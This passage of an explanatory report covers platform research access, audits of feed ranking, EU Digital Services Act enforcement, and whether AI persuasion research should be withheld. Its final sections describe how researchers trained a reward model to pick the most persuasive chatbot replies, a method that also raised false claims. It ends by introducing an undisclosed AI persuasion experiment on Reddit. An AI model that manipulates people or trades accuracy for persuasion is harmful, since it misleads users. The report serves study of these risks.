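Most of those clients want to know what people think of their products, which is harmless, but a political consultancy with enough money could buy the same service. The restrictions have mainly stopped people who can't pay for the data and won't risk a lawsuit, and academics tend to be in that position. A university's lawyers may forbid scraping that a small company in another country does routinely.

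Theft of data also continued after 2018. In April 2021 someone posted the phone numbers and other details of about 533 million Facebook users on a hacking forum. People had collected them by abusing a feature that finds friends from a phone's contacts. Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €265 million over this in 2022, after an inquiry covering May 2018 to September 2019. The API closures of 2018, already in force by then, did not block this route.

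It is harder to tell whether manipulation fell. Daniel Hickey and colleagues, who studied X until June 2023, found no drop in activity by coordinated accounts after Musk took over. But their data end only a few months after X ended free access, too soon to judge the effect of the new prices. To extend the study, they would have had to pay those prices. X itself has the best data for comparing the number of fake accounts before and after the change.

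Closing an API can still help. Without the change of 2014 and 2015, any popular quiz could have copied the details of millions of people who had never heard of it. The later closures may also have stopped small-time data thieves who could not write a scraper, though such people leave little trace when they give up. But someone who wants to abuse data at scale can usually buy or write a scraper, and can ignore terms of service that a university has to respect.

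### What the research APIs leave out

Platforms now answer complaints about closed APIs by pointing to their research programmes. In *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much of an ordinary feed a researcher can recover through two of these programmes.

Bekavac and Mayer ran two automated accounts set up to follow election news. One recorded TikTok's For You feed from July to November 2024, before the US presidential election. The other recorded Instagram's Explore feed in January and February 2025, before the German election. Both feeds recommend posts from public accounts to people who do not follow them. In about 200 hours, the accounts collected over 4,000 posts, along with everything the platforms sent to the browser. They then looked for the same posts through the official research tools.

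The researchers could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. The Instagram figure depends on Meta's old rule, which gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers.

| Minimum number of followers | Share of Instagram posts excluded |
|---|---|
| 25,000 | 49.4% |
| 1,000 (from November 2024) | 11.5% |
| 100 (from November 2025) | 2.5% |

According to the audit's dates, Meta had lowered the minimum follower count to 1,000 two months before the audit's observations on Instagram began. The widely quoted loss of half the posts therefore applies to a rule that Meta has since dropped, and follower limits now exclude about one post in forty. However, Meta changed the rule voluntarily and could change it back.

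The missing quarter of TikTok posts seems to have a different cause. When Bekavac and Mayer checked the posts again on 4 March 2025, 23% were no longer on the platform because someone had deleted them, hidden them or closed an account. At least a third of those posts had passed 100,000 plays. TikTok also leaves out posts by users under 18, but these made up less than 1% of the sample.

Removing deleted posts from research data protects people who regret what they wrote. It also removes posts that the platform took down for breaking its rules, which auditors of misinformation most want to see. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer on the platform, so researchers studying an influence campaign can lose their evidence before they finish. Keeping posts by politicians and other public figures, as Bruns and Vodden would like, would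 preserve a good part of the record without exposing ordinary users.

Researchers also get new material late. TikTok can take 48 hours to add a video to its research API, and Meta can take up to four days to add a new account. A fake account that reaches a million people the day before an election and disappears on election day may never appear in the data. Livestreams and Instagram Stories, which vanish after a day, are not included.

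The programmes also omit some of the metadata, the information attached to each post. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 pieces of information and the research API supplied 100. Bekavac and Mayer also quote a larger loss of 83% for TikTok, from other researchers' comparison in July 2023, when the API supplied 32 pieces and the website 186. The TikTok comparison is more than three years old, and the Instagram one covers only one post.

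Counting pieces of information also gives a trivial display setting the same weight as a record of a moderation decision. But some of the missing Instagram labels look important. Their names suggest they record whether Meta discouraged people from sharing a post, limited its distribution or detected that AI had made it. Meta does not document the labels, so outsiders can only guess what they mean. If the guesses are right, approved researchers don't get some of the information that each user's browser receives about how Meta treats a post.

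Request limits further restrict the data researchers can still get. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week and TikTok 1,000 a day. The automated accounts each saw 200 to 300 posts a day in about an hour of browsing. If a researcher needed a separate query for each post, a single Instagram feed would require 1,400 to 2,100 queries a week. Grouping posts into one query would reduce that number, but comments have a separate limit of 500,000 a week. One post in the sample had about 3.2 million comments, which would take seven weeks to collect.

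The audit covers two politics-focused accounts during elections, so its percentages may not apply to a feed about football or cooking. It also shows that outside scrutiny continued despite the restrictions. Bekavac and Mayer got a fuller record from two fake accounts than from the tools Meta and TikTok provide, and they recommend that the law let researchers collect public data themselves. Researchers can also ask volunteers to donate their own data. Both methods take far more work per post than a free API did.

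### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

Researchers who collect data without a platform's help risk being sued. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on the platform. X accused the Center of scraping posts in breach of the terms of service and of using another organisation's login to get X data from Brandwatch, one of the commercial monitoring firms. X sought tens of millions of dollars, mostly for lost advertising.

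A federal judge in California dismissed X's lawsuit against the nonprofit CCDH in March 2024. The judge wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", as Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. Civil liberties groups had argued that a company should not be able to sue for breach of contract to recover money it lost through criticism, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp's Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. X said it would appeal.

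The ruling did not give American researchers a general right to scrape. X had a real contract, and a company might do better if it could show that the scraping itself had cost it money, for instance by overloading its servers. The Center had to defend itself for eight months, and by the time it won, the Coalition's respondents had already dropped or changed their projects.

### A legal right to public data

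The European Union has tried to stop platforms from deciding which researchers get their data. Article 40(12) of its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services used each month by at least a tenth of the EU's population to give qualified researchers publicly visible data, in real time where technically possible. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. Article 40(4) covers data that is not public.

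In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. Of that, €40 million was for failing to give researchers public data, according to Marsh and Seiling's *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026). The rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and an unusable archive of advertisements.

X had approved no applications before 26 January 2024, five months after the duty began. By May 2024 it had accepted under 5%. Three employees handled the requests part-time. X rejected some researchers because they lived outside the EU, and others because they wanted to study what people did on the platform instead of its design. The Commission found that the law allowed neither reason. It also concluded that Article 40(12) does not require researchers to belong to an institution.

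Successful applicants got the same package that X sold to anyone for $5,000 a month. Privacy is therefore a poor explanation for the refusals, since rejected applicants could have bought the same posts. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) notes that even accepted applicants could collect only a tenth as many posts as under Twitter's academic programme, and by default only for six months.

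The advertising archive is even harder to explain as protection for users. Each search took at least 3 minutes and 20 seconds because the site made the browser check for a result 100 times, at two seconds per check, even when the report was empty. Some of the files repeated each entry as many as 57 times, according to Jackson and Szóka (2026), in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*. Such a delay discourages journalists with only a few hours to search but would barely hinder a spammer who can automate the process.

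Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision in January 2026 and called it a pretext for censorship. They objected that the Commission was applying European law to American data and helping researchers who favour censorship. Jackson and Szóka reply that the fine concerned posts already visible to any user, and that the American researchers whom X had rejected wanted to study risks in the EU. The Commission released its own version of the decision in May.

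The Commission also held that X may not use its terms of service to forbid qualified researchers from scraping public data, and that these researchers do not have to ask first. X can still block software it does not recognise, and a blocked researcher then has to prove that they qualify. The decision gives eligible researchers a defence in Europe that the Center did not have in California, but it does not protect them from being sued in an American court.

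In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that let eligible researchers scrape data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). A month earlier, the joint board through which national regulators advise the Commission had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to have it audited. The Commission then clarified several points that X must take into account. X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit, so it is too early to know whether more researchers will get data.

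In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access. In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the services under the strictest rules (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Reddit, which restricted its free API soon after Twitter did, will therefore have to give qualified researchers access again.

X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026, and the action plan does not stop that challenge, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The American government has taken X's side. A few weeks after the fine, the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. On 24 September the Justice Department applied to join the court case in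 support of X. The Commission replied the next day that it had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend its decision, as Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) disputes whether the EU can hold Musk and his other American companies liable for what X does in Europe. The General Court could annul the fine on those grounds without deciding whether X owed researchers the data.

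## What have outside studies of feeds found, and did platforms change?

Losing outside scrutiny does harm only if scrutiny finds problems and someone then fixes them. Researchers have learned a lot about feeds without the platforms' help, and leaks and lawsuits have revealed more. There is less evidence that platforms changed their feeds in response, so the fraction of harm that detection removes (c in the earlier model) could be small.

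### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking system chose for 806 American users with those the same people would have seen in a chronological feed. They collected the data in February 2023, shortly before Twitter ended researchers' free access to its API. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the API supplied the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

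The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings usually vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. People felt slightly worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

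The researchers asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, since a platform could argue that people simply like angry tweets. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent seems to be a poor guide to which political tweets people want.

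Optimizing for people's stated preferences would not be a simple fix. When the researchers reordered each person's tweets by those preferences, the top ten became less angry and less partisan, mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents remained about as common.

The study captured only one moment for each user, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed was also an imperfect baseline, because past recommendations had influenced whom people followed.

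### Reordering a feed without permission

To learn whether ranking affects people, researchers have to change what they see. A browser extension can do this without the platform's help. Suppose Ana opens X on her computer with such an extension installed:

1. X ranks her posts and sends them to her browser, with the political taunt first, then the news and her friend's photo.
2. The extension intercepts the list before the page displays it and passes it to the researchers' server.
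3. A language model on the server scores each political post from 0 to 8, with one point for each sign of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence or opposition to working together.
4. The server moves posts with four or more points far down the list and sends it back. Ana sees the news first and meets the taunt only if she keeps scrolling.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports this experiment, run on X during the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published a later version in 2025. The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants for a week. It delayed the first load by about three seconds for everyone, so participants could not tell their group from the wait.

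In one experiment with 727 people, the extension cut the treated group's exposure to hostile posts by 91%. Their feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.11 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. A second experiment, with 529 people, increased exposure by 23%, and feelings cooled by 2.48 degrees. The researchers equate these changes with roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

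People also felt less angry (by about 5 points out of 100) and less sad (by about 4) while scrolling through the calmer feed, but this had faded by the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in engagement, but this is weak evidence for their suggestion that a platform could adopt such a ranking with little effect on its business. Participants with the calmer feed reposted 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the control group. A drop of more than a third would matter to any platform, and the experiment was too small to show whether it was due to chance.

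An extension also works only with the posts that X has sent to the browser. It cannot restore a friendly post that X left out, or reveal the weights and predicted probabilities that X used to rank the posts. To show people more hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds. Their extension did not work in X's phone app. And no experiment on a thousand people can show how writers would behave if the whole platform stopped rewarding hostility.

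### What happened when people switched feeds

X already let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) needed no software to change the feed for their study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The survey company YouGov recruited the participants, 4,965 of whom finished.

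About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Among these people, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed came to see the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching did not change party loyalty or affective polarization, which is how much people dislike supporters of the other party compared with their own.

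Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, whose posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. The researchers also found that the ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news media.

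The evidence for political effects comes from only about 1,200 people, none of whom were using X's default feed. Many had presumably chosen their feed, and they may react differently from ordinary users. Still, nobody could have worked out from the ranking code and weights Twitter had released a few months earlier whether the feed would change opinions about Ukraine.

Outside research can be slow. This experiment ended in September 2023, and *Nature* published it in February 2026, a month after X had released the code for a rewritten ranking system. X could reasonably say that the results describe a feed it no longer runs.

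### What Meta's cooperation added

Platforms can run much larger experiments. During the 2020 US election, Meta paid for and worked on a set of studies with outside academics, who had the final say over what they published. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had agreed to take part, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Unlike a browser extension, this also changed what people saw on their phones.

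The people with a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts but about two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and affective polarization did not detectably change. A companion experiment led by Brendan Nyhan cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users, and it also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

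When the studies appeared in 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. That conclusion goes further than the experiments support. Guess and colleagues switched the ranking off for people who had used it for years, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect in that direction. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking may also influence people indirectly by encouraging everyone to write more divisive posts, which would appear in a chronological feed too.

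In September 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised a different objection in *Science*. During part of the experiment, Meta was using emergency changes to its ranking that it had introduced around the election, partly to reduce misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that these changes cut users' exposure to untrustworthy news by roughly a quarter. Readers of the original paper could easily have concluded that Facebook's ordinary ranking protected people from misinformation, even though the experiment had partly tested a temporary version.

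Guess and colleagues stood by their results and noted their paper's warning that the findings might differ at another time. Meta said it had announced the emergency measures publicly. The objection mainly affects the study's conclusions about untrustworthy news. It does not show that the usual ranking would have changed people's attitudes, and a randomized comparison between two feeds is valid even if one is unusual. But it shows how much outsiders depend on a platform to tell them exactly what they are testing. Michael Wagner, the academic the project appointed as its observer, judged the research trustworthy but thought Meta had too much influence over which questions were studied.

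| Study | Platform's help | People | Comparison | Effect on feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues, Twitter, 2023 | Public API only | 806 | Ranked and chronological tweets | Slightly worse straight after reading |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | None | 1,256 | Hostile posts moved down or added | About 2 degrees out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | None | 4,965 | Ranked or chronological feed for 7 weeks | None detected |
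| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Full cooperation | 44,764 | Ranked or chronological feed for 3 months | None detected |

These results can be reconciled. A chronological feed changes many things at once, such as how much politics people see and which news sources appear, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues removed almost nothing except hostile political posts, chose people who saw plenty of politics, and questioned them straight after the experiment. Ranking systems seem to favor angry posts, which seem to make people like the other party less, at least briefly. It is much less certain that ranking explains much of the long-term growth in polarization.

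### Leaks and court records

Much of the most damaging evidence came from the companies' own research. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had copied. In one internal study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The *Journal* also reported that staff had said a 2018 ranking change rewarded outrage, and that Mark Zuckerberg had been reluctant to adopt a fix widely if it reduced engagement.

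Facebook replied that the *Journal* had misrepresented the Instagram research. The company had asked about 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, and for all of them except body image, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse. Some of the studies were also very small. These are fair points, and people's opinions about what causes their unhappiness are weak evidence of the real cause. But readers could weigh the company's objections only because somebody had leaked the research.

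In October 2025 Reuters reported on an internal study in which Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers and checked what Instagram had shown them. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of what they saw was related to eating disorders or judged people's bodies, compared with 3.3% for the others. Meta's researchers cautioned that this did not show which came first, since unhappy teenagers may look for such posts. A spokesman said the study showed Meta's commitment to understanding young users, and that the company had since halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers saw. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the study because it matches survey answers to records of what each person saw.

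Lawsuits revealed other studies. In November 2025 lawyers for American school districts described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filing, Meta stopped the research and blamed the results on negative media coverage, and one employee compared staying silent to the way tobacco companies hid what they knew about cigarettes. Meta said it had ended the project because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, so those who already thought it was bad for them would expect to feel better.

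Every study of quitting social media shares that flaw, and researchers have published similar results despite it. In 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported that four weeks without Facebook improved people's well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. A team working with Meta later found an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations from a six-week break before the 2020 election. So keeping Mercury secret hid little about Facebook's average effect, which appears to be small. It mainly hid what Meta knew, which matters in court because a company's knowledge of a risk can affect whether it is liable.

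Another internal study emerged during a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. Project MYST, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents, found that parental supervision had little connection with whether teenagers could control their use of social media. Meta's lawyers said the survey was about whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, and that this is different from addiction. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their apps and awarded a young woman $6 million. Both companies disputed the verdict.

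TikTok ran an experiment without telling the public. It excluded about 10% of its users from design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, according to an internal review reported by Bloomberg. This group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, as Martin reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026). Companies need comparison groups to learn whether a safety feature works, but outsiders could not question the size or duration of this one because they did not know about it.

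Leaks may also discourage companies from studying their products. In 2025 current and former Meta employees told the US Congress that the company had tightened its rules on sensitive research after Haugen's disclosures, and that its lawyers had interfered with work on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing the research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022.

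### What the European Commission wants changed

The Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data and also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. In 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok and Meta four times of failing to do so, in cases about the design of feeds or the advertisements in them.

| Date | Company | Subject | Changes the Commission wants |
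|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the ranking |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add breaks, base the ranking less on engagement |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time |
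| 3 December | Meta | Scam advertisements | Verify advertisers, make scams easier to report, detect them better |

All four findings are preliminary and do not require the companies to change anything. At this stage, the Commission sets out its case, and the company can inspect the file and reply. The Commission must also consult a board of national regulators. If it then confirms its view, it can issue a formal decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

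The Euronews headline *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) could give the impression that the EU has already ordered the change, which it has not yet done. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). It later rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate".

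The Commission's evidence against Meta came from the company's risk reports, internal data and documents, and answers to requests for information, as well as published research and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction. The Commission has not said how much each source contributed. But it says, for example, that Meta disregarded information about how long children used Instagram and Facebook at night, which outside academics would find very hard to measure without the company's records.

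In the November case against TikTok, the European Commission obtained internal documents and data, ran its own tests and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that keeps offering more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They also concluded that TikTok's remedies barely worked, since refreshing the feed helped only briefly and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

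According to Martin, one official told reporters that the investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". So data and findings about effects can matter more to auditors than the method.

The Commission also keeps its specific testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which is the same reason platforms give for hiding their ranking rules. A company that recognised the test accounts could show them a safer feed. But while the tests stay secret, independent researchers cannot repeat them, and the public has to trust the regulator's account. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing old test methods after replacing them.

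A court may reject the legal basis for these cases. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) points out that the law does not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll, autoplay or optimizing for engagement. The law requires companies to reduce "systemic risks", and the Commission never issued guidelines explaining that this could mean turning off autoplay. A court could accept that the harm is real and still decide that Meta had no fair way of knowing what the law required.

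A final decision could also take a long time. The Commission decided its case against X about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At the same pace, TikTok would receive a decision on addictive design in July 2027, Meta in December 2027, and TikTok on its For You feed in April 2028, with any appeals to follow. Verfassungsblog describes the findings as an opening move in a negotiation, because a company might prefer to offer modest changes now rather than face years of litigation.

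### Where findings led to change, and where they didn't

The clearest change to a ranking weight came from staff inside Facebook. In 2018, the company began reducing the weight it gave to angry reactions, and in September 2020 it set the weight to zero. Its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and less violent content and were just as active as before, according to documents that *The Washington Post* reported in 2021. The weight reached zero about three years after the first internal warnings, and outsiders could not press the company to move faster because they did not know what the weight was.

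Public pressure has sometimes worked quickly. In September 2021, two weeks after the first articles in the Facebook Files, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In January 2019, YouTube responded to outside criticism by promising to recommend fewer misleading and borderline videos. By December, it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to.

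YouTube calculated that figure itself, and outsiders could not check it. Milli and colleagues note that later studies found people usually reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This might mean that recommendations had never been the main problem. But one of the best-known of these studies, by Annie Chen and colleagues, used data from 2020, after the change, so YouTube might equally have fixed the problem by then. It is difficult to tell which without good outside measurements from before 2019.

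Platforms can also reverse changes. Facebook began showing people less political content in 2021, after years of criticism, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would bring that content back. No outside study had shown whether the original change made users better or worse off.

There is no public sign that X changed its feed in response to any of the three academic studies. In August 2026, the feed still gave replies ten times the weight of likes. X later increased the "not interested" penalty, which gives more influence to what people say they want, but it could have done so for other reasons.

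Some problems persist even after a company reports them. In the December case, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had identified scam advertisements as a risk in its first four annual reports under the Digital Services Act, but that the risk had remained largely unchanged (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission estimates that Europeans saw millions of these advertisements billions of times. Meta can still contest the findings, but if they are correct, reporting the risk four times did little to protect people from losing money to scams.

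Companies also resist independent auditors. Scott and Jahangir report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rated it non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running, yet the company again refused to introduce age checks across its site. Pornhub argues that the checks would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites, but the auditor rejected that reasoning. The case concerns access to the site, not ranking, but it shows that a company can keep a practice after an auditor has found it non-compliant.

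These cases suggest that c varies widely and depends on who finds the problem. Academic studies of feeds have rarely had a visible effect on their own. Leaks, juries and regulators have had more effect because they threaten a company's reputation or money. Closing an API mainly shuts out academics, so it may do less damage than the number of cancelled studies suggests. But in the earlier platform example, secrecy does more harm than good once c exceeds about 6%, and a change like the one YouTube reported would easily exceed that.

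Academics can also influence platforms through regulators. The Commission reviewed published research before accusing Meta. In September 2026 it introduced the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin and other journalists that the Commission's TikTok investigation had directly inspired that rule. If the act passes, platforms will have to change the objective of children's feeds even if the weights remain secret.

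## Would withholding persuasion research slow persuasive AI?

Unlike a ranking system, which chooses among posts that other people have written, a language model can write a new message for each reader and answer that reader's objections. The earlier persuasion calculation strongly favoured secrecy, mainly because of the assumption that scammers would need two years to work out the method. Published experiments suggest that the real delay would be much shorter.

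### How researchers trained a persuader

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of how to make AI persuasive. The study covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Persuasion was measured as the difference in final ratings between people a model had tried to persuade and a control group that had chatted about something harmless, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

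The team tried the obvious way to train a persuader, having open models imitate about 9,000 conversations that had changed people's ratings more than expected. This training increased the change in ratings by 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

A reward model did better. It worked like this:

1. The team took 56,283 earlier conversations and cut each one after every turn, so that a seven-turn conversation became seven examples.
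2. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict, from each fragment, how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. They also trained it on related predictions, such as the person's next reply, so that it would not simply memorise the examples.
3. Suppose Ana now tells a chatbot that she opposes a new tax, which she rates at 30. A second model writes 12 possible replies. The reward model predicts where each would leave her, say at 32 after the weakest and 41 after the strongest.
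4. Ana sees only the strongest reply. She answers it, and the second model writes another 12.

The reward model raised persuasion by 2.32 points across two open models, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. On commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily, the average gain was only 0.63 points.

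| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | What an imitator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | A paragraph of instructions |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 | Tens of thousands of conversations |
| Imitating successful conversations | 0.26, not significant | Thousands of conversations |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.43 | Personal data |
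| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | A very large budget |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | 3.50 | Methods that OpenAI has kept to itself |

The change in the table that took the fewest resources worked about as well as the reward model. The small gain from tailoring is also a reason to doubt the bigger claims about Cambridge Analytica.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the team told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the accurate share by 2.22 percentage points in the open models, and OpenAI's update lowered it by 12.53. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, presumably because a model told to give many facts soon runs out of true ones. When the researchers told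 a large Llama model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

### What an imitator would gain

Someone trying to copy this work would learn from the study that a reward model works, that imitation doesn't, and that personal data adds little. That could save them months of failed experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues also published the training procedure and the exact wording of every persuasion strategy they gave the models. They warned that people with little computing power could use such techniques to get around the safeguards on commercial models.

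The danger from small groups is easy to overstate, though. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg said that very small, widely available models could become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. But the experiment used a massive proprietary model, GPT-4o, to judge the small model's replies. The team had trained that judge through OpenAI's paid service, and OpenAI can close a customer's account. Someone who used a small open model as the judge might gain less, but the study did not test this. OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o, and the March 2025 version shifted people's views by 11.76 points.

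An imitator would also have to pay for 56,283 conversations, which at nine minutes each would take about 8,400 hours. At an assumed rate of £9 an hour, paying participants would cost about £76,000 before fees, the same order of magnitude as the students' copy of GPT-2. A state or a well-funded political consultancy could afford that, but most lone scammers could not. Such states and consultancies are in the Goldilocks zone, where publication matters most.

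However, they could have found the method elsewhere. In 2021 OpenAI had described a question-answering system that generated up to 64 answers and kept the one its reward model scored highest, which is the same method with a different objective. *ToMAP* (2025), another openly published method for training persuaders, uses 18,200 training examples from a public debate forum instead of paid participants. Its persuaders were trained against other language models, so it is less certain that they would work on people.

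An imitator may be able to build a persuasive AI without access to persuasion research. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. They were also nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Most of the advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI restricted to human writing speed and length. Any strong language model writes quickly, so keeping persuasion methods secret would leave most of that advantage in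 place.

### What the researchers held back

Hackenburg and colleagues released their analysis code and aggregated data but withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. They gave no sign of withholding anything to prevent misuse. Withholding the conversations may have made misuse harder anyway, because they are the expensive part to produce. It also prevents auditors from reading what the models told people and checking the false claims for themselves.

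The statement on data and materials does not cover the trained models. The team could hardly have published the reward model anyway, because it was a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI hosted.

Withholding the whole paper would have deprived the public of evidence that persuasion and accuracy can conflict, and of the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o. Outsiders still don't know what OpenAI did to the model between August 2024 and March 2025, but they know that it became more persuasive and less accurate when it argued about politics. The researchers learned this by paying members of the public to talk to both versions.

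### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In November 2024 a team linked to the University of Zurich began testing AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part, on r/ChangeMyView. People on this Reddit forum, which has almost 4 million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who finds a reply convincing awards its author a "delta". Over four months the team's accounts replied to 1,061 posts without revealing that AI had written the replies.

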